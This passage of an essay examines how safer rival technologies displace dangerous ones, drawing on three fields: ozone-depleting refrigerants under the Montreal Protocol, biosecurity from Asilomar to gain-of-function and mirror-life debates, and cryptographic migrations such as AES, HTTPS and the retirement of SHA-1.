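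Suppose ten countries each suffer $1 of harm from every tonne of CFCs. Eliminating the easy half costs $4 per tonne, and eliminating the difficult half costs $15. Each tonne eliminated saves the countries $10 in total, so they can agree on the first half but not the second. If the work on the first half then brings the cost of the second down to $8 per tonne, they can agree on that as well. In 1990 governments did replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

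### How the treaty works

In the same example, a country acting alone would pay $4 to gain $1, so each would prefer to leave the cuts to the others. The treaty discourages this by barring members from trading controlled chemicals with non-members, and the original text also threatened a ban on goods made with them. A country that stayed outside would lose both its suppliers and its export markets. The treaty now has 198 parties, and 197 of them have ratified every amendment before the latest one. In November 2025, members suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first such suspension, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers United Nations talks.

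The limits fall in steps. Each country has to limit its production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. The original limits applied to a group of CFCs, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, and each country could decide where to cut. Users could repair leaks and recycle first, and leave the difficult uses until replacements were ready. Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without a new round of ratification.

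Developing countries had a grace period, usually ten years, during which they could increase their use of the old chemicals. Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, has paid the extra cost of switching. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after existing members had agreed to create the fund. The fund promotes substitutes to support a restriction, by buying new factory equipment for companies that will soon lose access to the old chemicals.

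Governments can apply for an exemption if a use is necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and has no acceptable alternative. The best-known case was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug into the patient's lungs. The most cited patent in Dugoua's sample covers an inhaler that uses HFC-134a instead. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that destroys ozone, and depend on recycled supplies of it.

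An applicant for an exemption has an incentive to say that no alternative is good enough. The treaty assigns that judgment to a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose members include engineers from the industries that have to switch. In 1989 the panel's predecessor concluded that rich countries could eliminate at least 95% of CFC use by 2000, which helped lead to the full phase-out. A regulator who relied on DuPont's forecasts alone would have had no independent check on them.

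The panel also estimates how much money the fund needs, and governments don't always accept its figures. AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the panel recommended between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reported that members agreed on $695 million in November 2026, almost half of it left over from earlier years. The United States had objected that the panel was estimating the cost of "maximalist" scenarios, and New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent.

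### Illegal production and a legal gap

CFC production for ordinary uses was due to end worldwide in 2010. But in 2018 scientists at NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% after 2012, or 13,000 tonnes a year. The pattern suggested unreported new production. Foam manufacturers in China then told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. One of those alternatives was an HCFC, which the phase-out had made scarcer and more expensive.

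Using data from measuring stations in South Korea and Japan, researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted producers. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the increase.

The episode shows that even when an adequate safer rival exists, some users may still go back to the dangerous technology if it is cheaper. Detecting the violations also depended on luck, because monitoring stations happened to stand downwind of eastern China. There are few stations in the global South, and scientists never located the rest of the emissions with confidence. In September 2026, Arete News reported a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. Two months later, treaty members failed to agree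 on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

The treaty exempts feedstocks, chemicals used up in making other products, and this gap may now matter more than the illegal factories did. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline. The researchers instead project losses of 3.6% for the rest of the century, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years (summarised by the International Institute of Refrigeration in *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*).

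The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss in 2026 to the weather.

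### A chain of substitutes

Each family of replacements removed the hazard that prompted the switch but had another of its own. The table compares one refrigerant from each family, including its warming effect over 100 years relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide.

| Family | Example | Damage to ozone, relative to CFC-11 | Warming, relative to carbon dioxide | Main remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
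| CFCs | CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | Ozone loss and warming |
| HCFCs | HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | Some ozone loss, warming |
| HFCs | HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | Warming |
| HFOs | HFO-1234yf | 0 | Below 5 | Persistent breakdown product |
| Hydrocarbons | Isobutane | 0 | Below 5 | Fire |

HCFCs still contain chlorine, but their hydrogen allows reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere to break down most of the gas before it reaches the ozone layer. Governments accepted HCFCs as a stopgap and added them to the treaty in 1992. Developing countries must end their use by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

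Producing HCFC-22 also creates HFC-23, a by-product that warms the planet 14,800 times as much as carbon dioxide and stays in the atmosphere for 222 years, according to IISD, a research institute. Factories can capture and burn it, but air measurements imply much larger emissions than governments report. In November 2026, treaty members agreed only to request more analysis and to encourage each other to share data.

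HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not harm the ozone layer. By 2016 their use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, as they replaced CFCs and HCFCs and more people bought air conditioners. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, from 1.45 billion to 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs by 80% to 85%, by 2036 in rich countries and by 2045 or 2047 in developing ones. The cuts should avoid up to 0.5 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100.

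HCFCs and HFCs were intermediate options, as gas was between coal and solar power. A kilogram of HFC-134a causes about an eighth as much warming as a kilogram of the CFC-12 it replaced, so the switch helped the climate too. But companies built factories and equipment around HFCs, and governments had to start a second phase-out with a new schedule and new compensation.

The hazards of these later substitutes were much less surprising than that of CFCs. Chemists knew that HCFCs contained chlorine, and climate scientists were already estimating the warming from HFCs by 1990. Governments chose them anyway because the treaty's purpose was to protect ozone. All 14 replacements in Dugoua's study are HCFCs or HFCs, and the treaty now restricts them all. The patents in her study measure how strongly a restriction can stimulate research, but that research went towards whatever the rules allowed at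 the time.

### HFOs and the acid they leave behind

A restriction also created the market for the newest family, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). A European law of 2006 required the air conditioners of new cars to use a gas with less than 150 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. DuPont and Honeywell, into which Allied had merged, developed HFO-1234yf to meet this limit. Its carbon-carbon double bond reacts readily with other molecules in the air, so the gas lasts only days or weeks and hardly warms the planet.

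When it breaks down, however, almost all of it turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries the acid into rivers, groundwater and crops, and no known natural process removes it at a significant rate. HFC-134a also produces TFA, but only a small share of the gas turns into it. Under a broad definition, TFA and many refrigerants are PFAS, the group of persistent fluorine compounds that newspapers call "forever chemicals". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), experts told treaty members in 2025 that nearly a third of the gases under the treaty can be classified as PFAS.

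Scientists and regulators disagree about how much this matters. The treaty's Environmental Effects Assessment Panel judged in 2024 that the risk to people and aquatic life was minimal at current concentrations. In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting PFAS in general, including HFOs, and German authorities have since proposed classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction.

The panel's judgement is reassuring about the present but less so about the future, because TFA accumulates for as long as people release its sources, and a harmful level would be very difficult to reverse. This is a reason to limit HFOs to uses that have no other good replacement. Household refrigerators have had one since the early 1990s, so HFOs aren't needed there.

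### The refrigerator that Greenpeace promoted

In 1992 most refrigerator makers planned to replace CFCs with HFC-134a. Greenpeace objected that this would protect the ozone layer but contribute to global warming. Doctors at a public health institute in Dortmund had already cooled a refrigerator with a mixture of propane and butane, cheap hydrocarbons that contain no fluorine. Greenpeace introduced them to DKK Scharfenstein, an East German manufacturer close to liquidation, paid for ten prototypes and collected tens of thousands of advance orders from the public.

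The large German manufacturers warned retailers that the new refrigerator was a fire hazard, but within about a year they were presenting their own hydrocarbon models. Greenpeace had left the technology, "Greenfreeze", unpatented so that anyone could use it, and it spread across Europe and then to China. Copying by competitors helped the climate but hurt the first manufacturer, by then called Foron, which went bankrupt in 1996.

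The absence of patents helps explain why chemical companies had not promoted hydrocarbons. A company can charge a high price for a new molecule it owns, but not for butane. The expected limit on CFCs gave private researchers a reason to find a replacement, and they naturally looked for one they could sell. A campaign group did not need to profit from the replacement, so it could promote one that nobody owned.

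Germany had already decided to ban CFCs, so every manufacturer needed a new gas within a few years. Greenpeace did not have to create that demand, but it changed which replacement the manufacturers chose.

Safety rules slowed the technology elsewhere. Regulators had written them for CFCs, which do not burn, and treated a flammable refrigerant as an unusual danger. In the United States, the EPA did not approve isobutane for household refrigerators until the end of 2011, and at first allowed only 57 grams in each. By then, millions of Europeans had used such refrigerators for years, with very few accidents.

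Caution is more reasonable for larger equipment. A whole-house air conditioner can hold several kilograms of gas, and a leak of that much propane could cause a serious explosion. The mistake was to treat a few dozen grams with much the same suspicion. If a safety rule describes the old technology instead of the risk it is meant to control, a rival with a different and smaller risk can fail to meet it. Changing such a rule promotes the rival at very little cost.

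### The rules in 2025 and 2026

European law now goes further than the treaty. Since January 2026, it has barred fluorinated gases, including HFOs, from new household refrigerators unless safety rules require them. It will also end the sale of new HFCs by 2050. In developing countries, a 67.5% cut in HCFCs took effect in January 2025. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment.

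World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In developing countries the fall began in 2023, a year before their first limit applied. This may be partly because the treaty bases most developing countries' limits on their average use between 2020 and 2022, which gave governments and importers a reason to buy heavily in those years and less afterwards. A few more years of data will show how much of the decline comes from substitutes replacing HFCs.

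Stricter US rules for new home air conditioners took effect in 2025, and manufacturers redesigned their products to use either a mixture of an HFC and an HFO or HFC-32 alone. In autumn 2025, the EPA proposed relaxing several of the deadlines. The manufacturers' trade association objected that keeping older equipment on the market would raise the price of HFCs, because the national limit on their total supply would continue to fall.

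## Biosecurity: safer research methods and the users who keep the dangerous ones

Biologists sometimes study dangerous microbes, or create new ones, to learn how diseases spread or to develop vaccines. These microbes can harm the public if they escape or if someone releases them on purpose. In 1973 smallpox virus from a London laboratory infected a visiting technician, who passed it to people outside, and two people died, as Peterson recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010).

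Most people who do dangerous research are trying to produce something useful, such as a vaccine or a scientific result. If a safer method gives them the same thing, they have little reason to keep using the dangerous one. A government can then restrict the remaining uses more easily, because it has fewer laboratories to inspect and fewer worthwhile projects to exempt, and anyone who still wants to use the dangerous method has to explain why.

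A terrorist would not switch to a safer method, however cheap or convenient it became, because it would not cause the harm the terrorist intends.

### The weakened bacteria of Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually put the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the hazards better, and laboratories complied.

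The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume their research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes days of argument over how to classify the hazards. The biologist Sydney Brenner then led a session on "biological containment", the use of bacteria and gene carriers too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not entirely new, but it offered a way to reopen blocked research, and one group worked late and had designed a safer carrier on paper by morning. Andrew Lewis had been the only member of the virus panel to insist on waiting for safer carriers. A day later the panel issued a unanimous statement in favour of biological containment.

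The conference then voted overwhelmingly that "work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". Much like the expected limits on CFCs, the pause had given every laboratory in the field a reason to want a safer tool. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss volunteered to make a strain of *E. coli* that would quickly self-destruct if it escaped.

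The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, issued formal rules in June 1976 that required weakened strains for many of the riskier experiments. In some cases the rules allowed a less secure laboratory if the strain was more thoroughly disabled. These lighter requirements were a way to promote the safer strains, but Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* reports that the strains were not immediately available and that few research centres had the costly secure laboratories. Most researchers could therefore work only with DNA from amphibians, fish and invertebrates. By February 1977 the strains were widely available, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, endorsed a recommendation to require them for all work at the second-highest level of containment.

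*Safety by design*, a review of safety methods in genetic engineering, reports that even industry used Curtiss's weakened strain for a time, but that users eventually abandoned it for strains that were easier to work with. People tolerated its poorer performance only while the rules made them. Some of the same weaknesses survive in today's ordinary laboratory strains, many of which cannot make certain nutrients for themselves. This safety feature also helps researchers, who use it to pick out the cells that have taken up a new gene.

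The hazard turned out to be much smaller than many had feared. Curtiss had at first wanted a wider moratorium, but in April 1977 he wrote that putting foreign DNA into *E. coli* posed no danger to anyone. Two months later, 50 specialists agreed unanimously that doing so could not turn the laboratory bacterium into a dangerous pathogen. The NIH relaxed its rules considerably in early 1979.

The weakened strains therefore probably prevented little disease, but they let research restart before anyone knew how dangerous it was. They also helped to settle that question. Peterson credits work on disabled strains with making the later reassurances better supported. When NIH scientists tested whether gene transfer could make *E. coli* dangerous, they used a weakened strain in a maximum-security laboratory. In Gans's model, it is better to look for harm in the laboratory before wide use, and a safer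 tool makes that search less dangerous.

In a foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimated that Asilomar and the committee that followed it delayed the field by two or three years at most. The strict rules also had a political drawback, because they alarmed people Brenner had hoped they would reassure. Some members of the public reasoned that if scientists needed a weakened strain, the ordinary one must be very dangerous.

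### Replacing experiments that enhance pathogens

In 2012 two research teams reported creating versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Biologists call such work "gain of function", a term that also covers many harmless experiments. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that funders should support safer research instead.

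They began with the risk of an accident. In American high-containment laboratories, people catch an infection from their work about twice in every 1,000 laboratory-years. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

Simple models give a 5% to 60% chance that one accidental flu infection starts an outbreak. The combined figures imply a 1% to 11% chance that a programme of this size would start one. If safer methods replaced nine of the ten laboratories, the chance would fall to between 0.1% and 1.2%.

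Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied in 2015 that an average for all such laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own, which took many extra precautions. He put the risk many orders of magnitude lower. A carefully run laboratory may well be safer than average, but Lipsitch and Galvani also worried that less careful ones would use the published results to repeat the work.

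Their ethical argument comes from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that American judges set out after the trials of Nazi doctors. The code permits a risky experiment only if its benefits justify the risk and no other method can provide them. It protects people who take part in experiments, but according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, Lipsitch and his co-authors think the principle also applies to research that endangers the public.

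The proposed alternatives include computer models, experiments on single viral components that cannot infect anyone, comparisons of viruses that already circulate, and research on universal flu vaccines, which would protect against many strains. Lipsitch and Galvani argue that these would be more useful as well as safer. They usually cost less, so researchers can examine many more variants. The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, so a result from one engineered strain may not hold for another.

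Critics also doubt the main public benefit that supporters claim, earlier warning of a pandemic. Between 2008 and 2013, most H5N1 sequences added to a major public database were more than eight months old when they became available. Even clear warnings did not always lead to action. Most live bird markets in China stayed open after H7N9, another bird flu virus, had infected people and shown worrying signs in laboratory tests.

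Supporters of the experiments reply that some questions can't be answered any other way. The ability to spread through the air depends on the whole virus, so researchers can't observe it in a single protein. Lipsitch and Galvani concede part of this point, and write that fully understanding how flu spreads among people will ultimately require studying intact viruses. They would begin with seasonal strains, to which people already have some immunity.

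Much of the disagreement is about what the safer rival has to achieve. American guidance from 2017 allowed funding for research that creates enhanced pathogens only if there was no "feasible, equally efficacious" and less risky way to address the same question, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objects that this rule overlooks experiments that address a different question but serve the same values. For example, developing a universal vaccine wouldn't show whether a particular bird flu virus could spread among mammals, but it may be the better way to save lives in the next pandemic.

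Evans's standard suits a public funder better, because taxpayers support this research mainly to improve health. It is also harder to apply. A reviewer can judge whether two experiments answer the same question, but comparing a ferret study with a vaccine programme means guessing which will save more lives, and basic research often proves useful in ways nobody predicted.

### American policy since May 2025

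The United States has changed its rules several times. It paused funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments in 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and wrote a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace that policy.

The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research funding for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the policy but missed the September 2025 deadline. The order also called for a strategy on privately funded research, which funding rules do not cover.

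Meanwhile, the NIH searched its own grants and that summer suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, which already kills more than a million people a year. Researchers objected that much of the suspended work could not start a pandemic.

The scientists at Asilomar also began with a pause, but they sorted experiments by risk and set out to develop a tool that would let most of them resume. The 2025 order paused a loosely defined group of experiments and had no comparable plan for safer methods. Such a broad restriction also stops work that has no good substitute, so researchers who might have supported a narrow rule oppose it. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the same problem by exempting essential uses, which an expert panel assessed.

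### Vaccine platforms and the risk of misuse

A vaccine platform is a standard way of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new disease by changing one component. In 2021, Jonas Sandbrink, the lead author of *Differential technology development*, and Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, compared platforms by how much developing them might help someone misuse biology.

They were most concerned about viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry a gene into the body's cells, as in the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. More people learn to engineer viruses by working to improve such vaccines, and some of their findings could also apply to dangerous viruses, although the vaccine cannot cause an epidemic. Sandbrink and Koblentz saw much less potential for misuse in RNA vaccines, such as those from Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech, because their developers do not have to engineer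 a virus. These vaccines deliver genetic instructions in tiny droplets of fat. Sandbrink and Koblentz recommended prioritizing investment in promising RNA vaccines.

Sandberg gives a more extreme example. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that would spread on their own between wild animals, to stop diseases before they reach people. A virus designed to spread poses risks, so he suggests delivering the vaccine without a virus. If that is impossible, he would prefer a method in which the virus cannot pass its modifications on to its descendants.

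RNA vaccines are an attractive safer rival to viral-vector vaccines because developers can also redesign them within days of learning a new virus's genetic sequence. Their drawbacks include the need for cold storage and protection against infection that fades within months. Switching to them would also remove only part of the danger, because more viral-vector research is for gene therapy, which RNA vaccines do not replace, than for vaccines.

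In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines like those used against COVID-19. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader platforms. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, citing studies in which the COVID-19 vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death.

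The stated reasons were the vaccines' effectiveness and side effects, not the risk that vaccine research could help an attacker. A few months earlier, the department had announced a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole, killed viruses. Manufacturers have to grow large quantities of live virus to make these vaccines, but not to make RNA vaccines. A government that doesn't consider misuse and accidents when choosing between vaccine platforms can easily move money away from the safer one.

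Other funders can make up some of the loss. The United States had also cancelled about $766 million of support for Moderna's bird flu vaccines in May 2025. That December, CEPI, an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, agreed to contribute up to $54 million to a late-stage trial. As Sandberg argues, a single funder can sustain a safer rival, but CEPI offered less than a tenth of the money the government had withdrawn.

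### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely one form of each, with right-handed building blocks in DNA and left-handed ones in proteins. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, and Ireland (2026) calls it strictly hypothetical in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

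In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to mirror ones. The natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might also be ineffective against them. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

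The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, one of the group, had worked towards a mirror cell before giving up the goal. She told NPR in 2025 that people have to worry about mirror life before it exists, "because once it's here, then it's too late" (Greenfieldboyce 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*).

The scientists did not ask for an end to research on individual mirror molecules. These cannot reproduce, and they could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make many of them without a living mirror organism, so a safer rival already exists for these uses. Forgoing mirror organisms therefore means giving up much less than the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA did, which halted some of the most promising experiments in biology.

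This helps explain why a ban might hold. Few people want the forbidden product, and bans on human cloning have held for the same reason. Sandberg gives another precedent, in which governments agreed in 1995 to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Interest in such weapons has stayed low, although armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors, which may partly circumvent the ban.

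Mirror biology has a similar problem, because better methods of making large mirror molecules would help drug developers, but some would also bring a mirror cell closer. A rule that bans only the final step is easy to state and leaves most research free, but it leaves little time to act if somebody ignores it. An earlier limit gives more warning but blocks more useful work.

This dispute was still open in 2026. In July, Ireland (2026) reported that experts broadly agreed creating mirror life would be a bad idea, but preventing it was proving difficult. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported that some scientists were pushing to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. In November, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Detection would help enforce a ban and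 might give earlier warning of a release, but it would not remove the organisms from the environment.

Mirror life also complicates the idea behind the Asilomar strains, that an organism cut off from nature is safe. Sandberg describes proposals to contain engineered organisms by giving them a different genetic code, so that they cannot exchange genes with natural ones. He adds that designers must make sure the new code does not give engineered organisms an advantage over natural ones. The Asilomar strains were safe because they depended on nutrients that only a laboratory supplied. Isolation from nature is much more dangerous when a microbe can feed itself and natural enemies cannot attack it.

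### Why one remaining user can matter so much

Suppose 1,000 laboratories use a dangerous method, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of accidentally causing an outbreak in any year. A safer method then becomes available, and 990 of them switch to it. In a second version, one of the ten remaining laboratories belongs to someone who wants to cause an outbreak and has a 10% chance of doing so each year. The table compares these cases with 1,000 factories that all use the same amount of a harmful refrigerant.

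| Case | Before the switch | After 99% switch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the refrigerant | 1,000 units | 10 units | 99% |
| Yearly chance of an outbreak, accidents only | 9.5% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Yearly chance of an outbreak, with one malicious user | 18.6% | 10.1% | 46% |

Promoting a safer method works about as well against laboratory accidents as against refrigerants, because both dangers shrink as fewer people use the dangerous technology. It works much less well when even one user intends harm. The numbers are invented, and a real attacker's chance of success could be far lower than 10%, but most of that chance would remain after everyone else switched to a better method.

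Governments also have time to correct a failure with refrigerants, as they did with illegal CFC-11 production, because a gas does not multiply after it escapes. If each person infected with a new virus infects two others within five days, one case leads to about a million new infections in the twentieth round, 100 days later. The size of the first release makes little difference.

An attacker's chance of success depends partly on what legitimate researchers do. If fewer laboratories create dangerous strains, there are fewer places to steal them from, fewer people with the relevant skills and fewer published results to copy. But knowledge that is already public stays public, so restriction and defence are still needed against the remaining danger.

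One restriction is to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers do not unknowingly sell dangerous sequences. Sandberg wants research into screening that does more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens. The May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise the federal screening rules, and they missed that deadline too. Screening delays few honest customers, so it hinders legitimate science much less than a ban on experiments does.

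A universal flu vaccine would remove one of the arguments for creating new flu strains, since governments would no longer have to guess which strain to prepare for. Like other defences, it would also protect people if restriction failed and someone made a new strain anyway, which a safer laboratory method cannot do.

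## Cryptography: standards, defaults and end dates

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Users can't tell a weak method from a strong one until somebody breaks it, and even then the victims may never learn that a stranger has read their messages. The risk often falls on someone other than the person who chose the method. For example, a shop with weak encryption on its website exposes its customers' card numbers.

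Price matters much less for encryption than it did for solar panels, because most encryption software is free. Compatibility matters more, because two computers can communicate only if both support the same method. A website that switches alone turns away visitors with old browsers, so website owners wait for visitors to update. Browser makers, in turn, keep supporting the old method because so many websites still need it. A subsidy would do little to break this lock-in.

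Replacing a cryptographic method usually takes six steps. Experts compare candidates in an open competition, a standards body publishes the winner, and programmers write free software for it. Makers of browsers and operating systems then turn the new method on by default, warn people who still use the old one, and finally remove the old one. The first four steps promote the safer method and the last two restrict its rival, though private companies usually impose these restrictions without any law.

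### An open competition for a new cipher

From 1977 the US government's standard cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its 56-bit keys had about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. Many people also distrusted DES because the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had influenced its design in secret.

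In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the technical standards for federal agencies, opened a competition for a successor. Anyone could enter, provided that the winning design would be royalty-free worldwide. NIST accepted 15 entries and published them for anyone to attack. The contestants had good reason to look for flaws in each other's designs, and cryptographers broke one entry, from Deutsche Telekom, at the first conference. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and a year later it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

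Many capable people tried to break AES during the competition and failed, which is evidence that the cipher is secure, though nobody can prove it. In Gans's terms, the competition was lab learning, because experts looked for the harm before anyone depended on the product.

A standard adopted without that scrutiny can spread a bad design just as effectively. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the NSA. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that its designer could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. The security company RSA still kept it as the default in one of its products until 2013, when leaked NSA documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this and NIST told people to stop using it.

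AES ran much faster in software than triple DES, a stopgap that applied DES three times, and from 2010 Intel built special instructions for AES into its processors. Even so, NIST allowed triple DES until the end of 2023, 22 years after it published AES. Banks had built triple DES into cards and payment terminals, and some terminals could not run AES.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

In 2015 most web pages still travelled unencrypted, so anyone on the same wireless network could read or change them. To offer encrypted pages, a website needs a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, confirming that a particular key belongs to that site. Certificates usually cost money, and site owners had to install them by hand and remember to renew them.

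Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority whose founders included Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opened to the public in December 2015. It issued certificates for free and supplied software that fetched and renewed them automatically. By February 2020 it served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

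Even with free certificates, the owner of a small blog had little reason to encrypt the site, so browser makers added pressure. Chrome and other browsers let only encrypted sites use certain new features, such as access to a visitor's location. In January 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. Firefox's measurements show how the share of encrypted page loads grew.

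| Date | Encrypted share of page loads in Firefox | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | 39% | Let's Encrypt opens |
| January 2017 | 50% | Chrome labels unencrypted password pages |
| June 2017 | 58% | |
| February 2020 | 81% | Chrome has labelled all unencrypted pages since July 2018 |

The share rose by about ten percentage points a year both before and after the warnings began, so these figures don't show which step mattered most. But the last websites to switch are usually the least willing, so growth would probably have slowed without the warnings. It also helped that Google had ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results since 2014, and that large hosting companies turned encryption on for all their customers at once.

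By mid-2026, people browsing the web rarely came across an unencrypted page. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of requests from people were encrypted, compared with 87.8% from automated programs. Its data come from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites. Warning labels have no effect on automated programs, so the remaining users of unencrypted connections are disproportionately machines that nobody has updated. Google announced in 2025 that Chrome would soon ask people for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, which comes close to removing access to such sites.

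### Twelve years to retire SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Certificate authorities sign the fingerprint of a certificate instead of the whole text. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same fingerprint, one harmless and one that impersonates, say, a bank, he can ask an authority to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other.

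The hash function SHA-1, a standard since 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. A stronger family of hash functions, SHA-2, had been free to use since 2001.

NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010 and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Most websites kept using it until after Microsoft announced in 2013 that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates from 2017, and Google announced in 2014 that Chrome would gradually mark sites that used them as insecure. Chrome began with certificates that would still be valid in 2017. Owners whose certificates expired sooner could switch at their next renewal without their sites ever showing a warning, but those with longer-lasting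 certificates had to replace them early. Certificate authorities agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates after 2015.

Facebook and Cloudflare objected shortly before that last deadline. Many old phones could not use SHA-2, and Cloudflare estimated that 37 million people, many of them in poor countries, would lose access to encrypted sites. The two companies wanted authorities to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for old devices only. But a forged certificate would also have worked against any modern browser that still accepted SHA-1, so continuing to issue them would have prolonged the danger to other users. The industry kept its deadline but made a few narrow exceptions, including one in 2016 for the payment company Worldpay, which had more than 10,000 card terminals that could not handle the new certificates.

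SHA-1's share of encrypted traffic in Firefox fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities in January 2017, twelve years after the first warning about SHA-1. Four weeks later Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, the first such pair anyone had made. Other software still uses SHA-1, and NIST wants it gone by the end of 2030.

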